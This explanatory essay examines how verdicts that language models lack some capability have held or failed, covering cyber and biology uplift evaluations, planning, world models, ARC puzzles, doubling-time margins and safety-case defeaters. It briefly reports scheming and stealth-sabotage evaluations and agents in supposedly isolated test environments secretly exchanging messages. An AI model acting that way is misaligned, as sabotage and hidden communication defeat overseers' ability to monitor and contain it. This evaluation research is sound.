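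Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. At 95% confidence, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above 26%, while 200 rule out rates above 1.5%. Each of the 13 failures is therefore more reassuring the more attempts Google made at that challenge.

The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar pattern in 2025 on a simulated network with nine objectives. It published results for the first three, and models increasingly achieved the easiest of these but rarely the other two. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The 2025 tests are therefore weak evidence about what these recent models can do.

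### Novices in a biology laboratory

Evaluators often assess biological risk by testing what a model knows. Google considers the information in its multiple-choice tests necessary but not sufficient for helping someone cause harm, so it treats a low score as indirect evidence that a model can't provide such help.

Low scores have become rarer. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models of 2025 scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The remaining question is whether this knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

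*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. 76 of them could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had received four hours of training in using language models. The people who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

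The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

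Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

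Tests done on a computer (*in silico*) had suggested a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four, raising their accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they used a model. To recover the virus, a person would also need to carry out the plan, notice when something has gone wrong and recognise bad advice.

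Hong and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have known how to use the models well. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But heavier users did no better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. Neither comparison shows that using a model more causes success, since people who are doing well may use it differently from people who are stuck.

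The trial also casts doubt on a common reason for thinking that novices can't do this work. Experts expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Either the task needed less tacit knowledge than experts thought, or people could get enough of it from videos and practice. Either way, an evaluator who argued that a novice couldn't grow cells without a mentor would have been wrong. The participants weren't complete outsiders, though, since half of them came from biological fields.

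Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But later models may help more, and people may become better at using them. In this trial, high scores on knowledge tests didn't lead to a large increase in completed work for these novices with these models, which isn't enough to conclude that models can't help novices.

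### Which premise gave way

The conclusion about replication was sound for the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested, because they were weak at setting up lasting copies as well as at tasks with obvious substitutes. Google's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro and cyber attacks was also reasonable at the time, provided that the model was given enough attempts at the 13 full attacks. Google based it on the model's failures at those attacks, not on a claim that attacks require a skill the model lacked. Both conclusions could become wrong as models improve.

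The scheming verdict rested on a more doubtful requirement, that severe harm takes the stealth of a highly skilled saboteur. The verdict could be wrong even if models' scores don't improve, because rerunning a test shows whether a new model has gained a component, not whether the capability requires it. Gemini 3 Pro would have solved 1 of the 4 stealth challenges either way. To check the requirement, someone has to look for ways of causing the harm with less stealth, as Barrett and colleagues did.

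## How past verdicts on language models have fared

Since at least 2020, researchers have argued that language models can't do certain things because they lack a particular component. Newer models provide a check on these claims. If a model does what a claim ruled out, there are three possible explanations:

- The capability never required the component.
- The model had the component all along.
- Developers added the component later.

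The original verdict could have been correct at the time only if the last explanation holds. A model's success alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Meaning and arithmetic

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to convey, which is usually something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that no amount of text is enough.

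In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies. It can imitate small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. They put the bear question to GPT-2, and one of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store.

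They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. Their argument assumes that arithmetic requires a connection between number words and numbers (the requirement premise) and that text can't supply one (the absence premise).

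This verdict failed almost immediately. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when its prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3 is a better counterexample than today's chatbots because it was trained only to predict text, while developers also train chatbots on human ratings and often on images.

It is less clear which premise was wrong. Perhaps a system can learn how number words relate to one another without connecting them to anything else, in which case arithmetic doesn't require meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Or perhaps those relations are most of what number words mean, and text supplies them. Bender and Koller accept something similar for programming. They argue that a model can't learn to run Java programs by reading Java code, but concede that published code includes tests that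 pair inputs with outputs, from which a suitable learner could get part of the meaning.

Bender and Koller also considered systems that had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translated sentences. They acknowledged that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They responded that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be true, but it gives up the premise that a system must understand language to translate it. If every success is taken to show that the task didn't require meaning, the claim that models lack meaning doesn't rule out success at any task.

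Their picture example has fared better. They imagined a model trained on text and on photographs, but never on anything that links the two, which then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Such a model really does lack a required component. They thought that text paired with photographs could supply it, and developers have since trained models on such pairs.

Gary Marcus has made a similar diagnosis of more recent systems. In *Statistics versus Understanding*, he uses the example of watches, which advertisers usually photograph at ten past ten. A system that draws that time whatever the user asks for is following the most common pattern instead of the request. In his article about "The Illusion of Thinking", Marcus drew the much broader conclusion that nobody will "solve physics" with systems that can't manage the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

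The requirement premise would be that anything capable of great discoveries in physics can reliably solve that puzzle. This is doubtful even for people, since Marcus had conceded that many make mistakes with eight discs, and a physicist who made them could write a program to solve it. No AI system has solved physics, so the conclusion may still be right, but failures at the puzzle are poor evidence for it.

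### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how an environment is arranged and how it changes. People who doubt that language models have one often argue that the models learn only which words tend to follow which.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this on the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could work out from its internal activity which squares were occupied and by which player's pieces. When they edited that activity to change a piece on the internal board, the model switched to predicting moves that were legal on the edited board. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT as evidence that such representations can emerge from predicting sequences.

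Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that common tests for world models are too easy. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000. A model that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but more than 99% of the time its next move is legal, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two stricter tests:

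- If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- If they lead to different positions, the model should accept the continuations that are legal from one position but not from the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turns were nearly always legal. But the models did badly on stricter tests, and the maps reconstructed from their output included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also broke down when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. They reported similar incoherence for Othello and logic puzzles.

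In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the most accurate taxi model, which had been trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal activity when the taxi was there. With these averages, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They could also usually work out which intersection a turn would lead to.

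They then checked whether the model used this information. They took rides in which the taxi was one move from its goal and edited the model's activity to match a different intersection, also one move from the goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the new location more than half the time, so it had a good map and used it.

The model's main problem was keeping track of the taxi's location. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger. The model may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real location. This happened especially when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal, a situation that almost never came up in training. When Beckmann and colleagues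 artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The verdict was therefore right in practice, because this model can't be relied on to get a taxi around roadworks. But the explanation, that predicting turns could never produce a map, was wrong. It would lead an evaluator to expect every model of this kind to fail badly, yet a smaller model trained on the same kind of data succeeded on 77.5% of detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a model to also predict its own next internal state gives a more consistent map.

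Vafa and colleagues' diagnosis fits two of their other models better. These models were trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes and almost never completed a detour. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections from the models' activity. Even these results don't prove that the models had no map, because the identification method works only if a model both represents an intersection and keeps track of being there.

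*Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, reported the research as evidence that the strongest large language models lack an accurate picture of how the world works. The Manhattan results can't support that claim, because they come from models trained only on taxi directions.

### Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues also used, the planner can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives the common explanation that language models find this hard because a valid plan requires keeping a consistent picture of the blocks through many steps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic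 Enhancement* (2026) also calls structured world models a prerequisite for reliable planning.

The best-known verdict came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which developed a set of planning tests called PlanBench. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of its Blocksworld tasks. When the group replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved very few, which suggested it had relied on familiar wording. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves and should work with external checkers. One of its reasons was that a model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. Like the Sikkas' argument, this reason doesn't apply to a model that can write at length before answering.

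*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need plans of at most 16 steps. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with up to 477 blocks. The models couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also made a version in which random strings replaced all the names.

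| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Some of the plans were very long. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps, nearly seven times as many as the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi requires.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the puzzle despite the random names, so it may have remembered similar tasks. But it recognised only four of the eight domains. Changing the names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains, from 104 to 97, and also by seven in the four it never recognised, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its success, the fall should have been much larger in the domains it never recognised.

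Scores on PlanBench have risen too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that, without help from a conventional planner, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of its task sets, including Blocksworld with scrambled names. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, but its scores varied widely between the task sets.

Developers probably added the missing component. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement likely comes from specific training on problems that require reasoning. The improvement doesn't show that GPT-5 represents the blocks consistently in its internal activity, since it can also write down their positions as it works.

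Part of Kambhampati's verdict still holds. A conventional planner can guarantee that its plans are valid, and some planners can guarantee that no shorter plan exists. A language model can't guarantee either, so Corrêa and colleagues needed a program to check the plans. Conventional planners also run on a single processor core and typically take seconds, while the models need far more computing power. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about directing planetary rovers, while one conventional planner solved 34.

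*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still repeats the broader verdict, citing work from 2023 and 2024 for the claim that standard models fail reliably beyond a few blocks, even when they reason step by step. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) instead retests models on Blocksworld with scrambled names, to find out whether they can work from the structure of the problem alone.

### Adapting to novelty

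François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system can become skilled through a lot of practice, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. To measure that efficiency, he created a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers doesn't help.

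Chollet argued that language models scored poorly because they retrieve procedures learned in training but can't combine them into a new one for a new kind of problem. The evidence fitted this for years. GPT-3 scored zero, and in 2024 GPT-4o scored about 5%. But in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored about 76%. Chollet accepted that this was a real change, writing that language models had long lacked the ability to build new procedures out of old ones and that OpenAI's reasoning models had fixed this.

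Chollet therefore concluded that developers had added the component. Results on ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder set of grid puzzles, make this harder to accept as a full explanation. The best score was 3.0% in May 2025, when reasoning models were already available, and reached 92.5% by July 2026. If reasoning at length had supplied everything that adapting to novelty requires, the early scores should have been higher.

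The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the solver has to explore to find out what the goal is. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people can solve all the games, but the best leading model scored only 0.5% around their release in March 2026. That September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

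Reasoning at length was probably one of several missing components. Exploring a game also requires a record of what the solver has tried, and the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that software around the model can keep part of that record. The verdict again depends on whether the system being judged is the model alone or the model with its software.

The scores also don't show that a model learns efficiently, which was Chollet's original concern. Developers can generate large numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and o3 had trained on ARC's public examples. A system that needs a million practice puzzles to do what a person does after three examples has the skill but didn't acquire it efficiently. Chollet's criticism of how a model learned can therefore still be true after the model passes the test, but the claim that models can't solve such puzzles is now false.

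### Creativity and the missing update

Some people think models still lack something more fundamental. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen and Demski (2025) debate whether artificial general intelligence is likely within about five years. Benson-Tilsen emphasises the ability to come up with ideas instead of copying them. He says a child largely works out the concept of a chair alone and later attaches the word to it, whereas language models don't form concepts this way.

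His argument is roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A given piece of silicon doesn't implement those ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't turn into bridges by chance.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas.
4. So we should be very uncertain about when general intelligence will arrive, which makes confidence in an early date unreasonable.

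Abram Demski accepts that steel doesn't become a bridge by chance, but points out that a bridge is much more likely when people are trying to build one. He also asks whether a similar argument would have shown that bridges were a long way off. This is a good objection to inferring a long wait from the first two steps, but not to the third step, because people can try to build something for centuries without having the ideas they need.

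Some people cite how much language models can now do as evidence that researchers do have the ideas. Benson-Tilsen replies that when a model does something impressive, these people conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task requires less general intelligence than they thought. A success therefore counts against both the requirement premise and the absence premise of the component argument.

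How much the success counts against each depends on how likely it was without the component. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has general intelligence, and a 90% chance that it could hold a fluent conversation if it did. The model then holds a fluent conversation.

| Chance of fluent conversation without general intelligence | Chance that the model has it, given the conversation |
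|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) ≈ 91% |
| 50% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 17% |

Benson-Tilsen advises moving towards the second row. Demski partly agrees, since he had expected conversation this fluent to come with much more understanding. But anyone who raises the figure in the first column after every success can never learn from a model's behaviour that it has the component. To avoid this, they have to choose the figure before the test.

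Demski makes a related complaint when Benson-Tilsen dismisses an experiment in which models worked out facts that their training data only implied. A model could sometimes write the code for an unnamed function, for example, after seeing only its inputs and outputs. Benson-Tilsen says this shows a model attaching a label to a concept it already has, and that this isn't the important part. Demski says this reply feels like "god-of-the-gaps arguing", after the habit of crediting God with whatever science can't yet explain. Creativity can be defined in many ways, and it is easy to choose a definition that covers whatever models haven't done yet. Demski asks for a concrete prediction, such as how models would do on a test of new analogies.

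Benson-Tilsen has a reason to expect a gap regardless of which tasks models currently fail. Mathematicians rarely write down the false starts and half-formed ideas that lead to a proof, so a model trained on their papers gets the results but little of the process. Demski replies that models can also learn from their own attempts when a program can check the answers. The open question is whether this practice teaches the process that the papers leave out.

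Kaj Sotala's position is even harder to test. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes simple tasks that models failed despite their other abilities. In one story, a character left an item in a jacket in a closet, then touched it in her pocket later in the scene. In a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares, Claude made pieces vanish and reappear, and four other models moved a piece diagonally, which isn't allowed.

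Sotala concludes that models can't generalise to problems unlike those in their training, and that general intelligence will require a breakthrough. But he says later models' success at all these tasks will be "zero evidence" that they are closer to general intelligence, because developers can read about specific examples and easily train models on them.

He is right that publishing a test makes it less useful, but its usefulness falls to "zero" only if developers are certain to train on the examples. Suppose a model that can generalise always passes, and one that can't passes 10% of the time, or always if it has trained on these tasks. If there is an even chance that the second model has trained on them, it passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Passing is then 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as likely for a model that can generalise, which is weak evidence. For tasks that no developer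 has seen, passing would be ten times as likely.

Evidence against Sotala's view would have to come from tasks that nobody could have trained a model on. An evaluator could write many simple, varied tasks, keep them private, and give them to each new model once. If models kept passing at about the rate people do, the claim that they can't generalise would be hard to defend. Corrêa and colleagues' new planning tasks come close to this, although the kinds of puzzle were familiar.

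One of Sotala's examples also needs a different explanation. He first asked Claude how to solve this kind of sliding puzzle in general, and it described a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the specific puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. Claude evidently had the capability, at least when it could run code, but didn't use it when he asked directly.

### The mathematics of 2026

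Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of these views, because no model can have copied the answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

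When Demski asked models to prove new theorems, their proofs looked plausible but usually contained a basic error, such as assuming the conclusion. Newer models made errors that were harder to spot. A proof that passes Lean's check can't contain an error of this kind, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. A manuscript without a Lean proof could contain such an error, so it is weak evidence until mathematicians have checked it.

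The verified proofs are strong evidence against any claim that language models can only repeat arguments they have seen. They are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, because a new theorem may follow from existing concepts by a long chain of known kinds of steps. Demski himself distinguishes drawing every conclusion that existing knowledge implies from inventing new concepts. Better evidence would be a definition or method that a model introduced and mathematicians then found useful for other problems. It would also help to know how much people guided the model and how many failed attempts it made, which outsiders can't check while the model remains unreleased.

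The results weaken Sotala's position more directly, since proving something new is a way of handling novelty. He could answer that a system can be excellent at mathematics and still lose track of a jacket. That may be true, but he would then be claiming that models generalise unevenly, not that they can't generalise.

### Verdicts that held

Demski and Benson-Tilsen agree that a language model can learn very little after training. The narrow verdict that a model with frozen weights learns nothing lasting from a conversation is still true. It has lasted because it follows from how developers run these models, not from a comparison with people or a failed test. It would no longer hold for a system whose developer updated the weights during use.

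Such a system might still improve at a job over several months, since it can keep notes. Benson-Tilsen doubts that even continued training of the current kind would let models form new concepts as quickly as people do, and nothing here settles whether that doubt is correct.

The verdicts in this section aren't a random sample, so their failures don't show how often such verdicts fail in general. Developers are more likely to work on a weakness that a famous paper has described, and researchers are more likely to retest it. People rarely write about obvious verdicts that hold, such as that GPT-2 can't process audio. Newer claims, including Benson-Tilsen's and Harth's forecast about thought assessors, have had little time to fail. Nearly all the cases come from a period when models were improving very quickly, so verdicts about a more settled technology might last longer.

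| Who made the claim | Capability ruled out | Component said to be missing | Evidence since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Simple arithmetic by a model that trains only on text | A connection between words and the world | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers | Requirement false or component already present |
| Bender and Koller | Answering questions about photographs | Training data that links words to images | Developers trained models on text paired with images | Component added later |
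| Marcus | Solving physics | Reliable performance on simple puzzles | Models write much longer valid plans, but none has solved physics | Verdict still standing, but the requirement is doubtful |
| Vafa and colleagues, on the random-walk model | Reliable rerouting around detours | A coherent street map | Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the model | Component already present; rerouting still unreliable |
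| Vafa and colleagues, on the shortest-route models | Reliable rerouting around detours | A coherent street map | Few intersections are identifiable inside the models | Verdict still standing |
| Kambhampati's group | Finding valid plans without help | The ability to reason through a plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard tasks | Component probably added later |
| Kambhampati's group | Guaranteeing valid plans without help | A sound way to check plans | Corrêa and colleagues still needed a checking program | Verdict still standing |
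| Chollet | Solving unfamiliar puzzles | The ability to build new procedures | Scores rose from 3.0% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 | Component at least partly added later; efficiency still in doubt |
| Benson-Tilsen | General intelligence with current methods | The ability to originate concepts | Models have proved new theorems, but their use of new concepts is unclear | Verdict still standing, but largely untested |
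| Sotala | General intelligence without a breakthrough | The ability to generalise to new problems | Models have solved new planning tasks and proved new theorems | Verdict still standing, but weaker |
| Benson-Tilsen and Demski | Lasting learning from conversations | Weights that change during use | Notes can replace some of this learning | Verdict still standing for models with frozen weights |

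## Stating a verdict and knowing when it expires

The claim that a model learns nothing lasting from a conversation holds only while its weights stay fixed. Every verdict that a model can't do something depends on conditions like this, so an evaluator should record them with the verdict. Otherwise someone may read "this model can't plan a band's tour" and apply it to the same model with a calendar, a map and a much larger budget.

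| Condition | What to record | A change that could end the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version | The supplier replaces it with a newer one |
| Tools | The software it can use | Someone connects it to a browser |
| Memory | How much text it can take in, and what it keeps | It gets a folder for notes |
| Budget | The tokens, money and attempts allowed per task | Prices fall and users allow ten times as many tokens |
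| Users | Who can use it and what they know | An expert takes over from a beginner |
| Environment | The networks, people and other systems it can reach | Another AI system joins the same network |

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control which version it is using. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that such models can change without notice. Evaluators can also be wrong about the environment. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research found that AI agents in supposedly isolated test environments had been exchanging messages, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

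### How a missing component arrives later

The simplest way to add a component after a test is to let the model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens than published tests usually allow. They also gave the models a makeshift memory by having software replace the earlier part of a run with the model's own summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each question, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

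*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures the effect of spending by comparing models' full runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, with what the same runs would have achieved under a cap of $0.80 per challenge. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) measures the effect of training by comparing the language model Qwen3-14B before and after fine-tuning on artificial examples of security work.

| What the model gained | Test | Rise in score (percentage points) |
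|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens instead of 1 million | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 |
| 5 million tokens instead of 64,000 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 |
| 30 million tokens instead of 16 million | SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 |
| 10 million tokens instead of 16,000 | HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 |
| Further answers, without feedback | Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 |
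| Further answers, with feedback | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 |
| No $0.80 cap | Cybench | 2.6 (GPT-5.5) to 18.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Fine-tuning | NYU CTF Bench (security) | 5.7 (from 2.0% to 7.7%) |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

A small gain from one addition doesn't show that other additions won't help. HealthBench scores hardly rose with more tokens but rose by 14 points when models could submit more answers. GPT-5.5 gained little from a larger budget because it solved most of its Cybench challenges for less than $0.80. On a separate network defense test, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement.

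McFadyen and colleagues have a simple way to tell whether a test stopped too early. They compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

This measure, g, is the number of points the score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as a plateau. Suppose a model solves 40.0% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 40.9% with 50 million. Then g is 0.9/log₁₀(2), or about 3, so the score is still rising even though the two results are close. On a set of 71 security challenges, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A low score that has reached a plateau is better evidence of a missing component than one that is still rising, though a different scaffold might raise either.

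Tools and other models can also supply what a model lacks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more computing power developers would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power. On those questions, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. On a set of mathematics problems, adding a second model to choose the best of 100 answers helped more than a 26-fold increase would have.

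Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These estimates are rough, because the results came from other people's papers, which may have used tests that favoured the new method, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Still, the low cost is a problem for anyone issuing a verdict, because many people who could not train a leading model can add a tool to one, and the evaluator may never hear about it.

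A person can immediately supply a component that an AI system lacks. For example, an accomplice could pass a bank's identity check for it. Even slight help can matter, as on Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback on whether each answer was right nearly tripled the benefit of submitting further answers. A user who can recognise a correct answer could provide the same feedback.

### Working out a margin

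Because of such additions, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means taking precautions while a model is still below the level considered dangerous. To work out how long a buffer will last, an evaluator needs to measure the component and estimate how fast it is improving.

One possible measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at tasks of that length 50% of the time. If a component requires a horizon of 16 hours and the model's horizon is 2 hours, the model's horizon has to double log₂(16/2) = 3 times.

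How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR (2026) reports that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 on its newer set of tasks, compared with 109 days on the older set. For security tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and later roughly halved that figure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

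| Doubling time | Time for the horizon to rise from 2 to 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 12 months |
| 109 days | about 11 months |
| 89 days | about 9 months |

An evaluator who issued a verdict in November 2025 and assumed a doubling time of 8 months would have expected the margin to last until November 2027. With a doubling time of 4 months, it would last only until November 2026.

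Testing with a small token budget can also make the margin look much larger than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of security task that leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours, which is 2.8 doublings with no new model. If the component needed 16 hours on this measure, the remaining gap would close in about three weeks at four months per doubling.

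These trends describe successive models. The horizon of a model with fixed weights changes only if someone gives it more tokens, better tools or other help, so the trends are most useful for a service whose supplier may replace the model. A verdict about one fixed version instead needs a margin for later additions, and that margin may have to be large. AISI found that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget increased.

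A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to occasional successes on longer tasks. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. If it completes two-hour tasks half the time, its odds on a 16-hour task are 1 to 8, so it will succeed about 11% of the time. For dangerous capabilities, an evaluator should therefore measure the horizon at a much lower success rate.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the threshold in this example is 16 hours. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so a model with a longer horizon may already be in use. METR thinks its newer tasks probably follow a slightly different trend from the older ones, so part of the fall from 109 to 89 days may come from the choice of tasks. The longest of the UK AI Security Institute's security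 tasks takes 12 hours, so the institute's estimate of 14 hours is an extrapolation.

The component may not follow the trend in horizons. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. Some components have nothing to do with task length, such as a network connection, which a system gains when someone plugs in a cable. It is better to track scores on the component itself and use the horizon trend only as a rough guide to how often to retest.

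### Recording the doubts

Safety cases have a standard way of recording why a conclusion might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the cyber-attack template by Goemans and colleagues.

The template breaks claims into parts, a process called decomposition. In Barrett and colleagues' illustration, a developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The stages fit within seven days only if each starts as soon as the last one ends, so the developer has to state that assumption as a separate claim and defend it.

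The template also replaces "something measured" with "something useful". This step, from failing a proxy task to being unable to carry out a real attack, depends on the requirement premise.

Defeaters, the reasons why a step might fail, come in three kinds. Each could apply to a claim that a model can't remember earlier conversations because it failed a memory test:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a user's record of the model correctly recalling last month's conversation.
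- An undermining defeater is a fault in the evidence, such as test software that crashed in half of the runs.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the model may really have failed the test, but only because the evaluator had switched off the notes folder that it normally uses.

Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim counts as unsupported until someone has dealt with every defeater or explicitly accepted the remaining risk. They suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to be correct, would most damage the argument and take little work to investigate.

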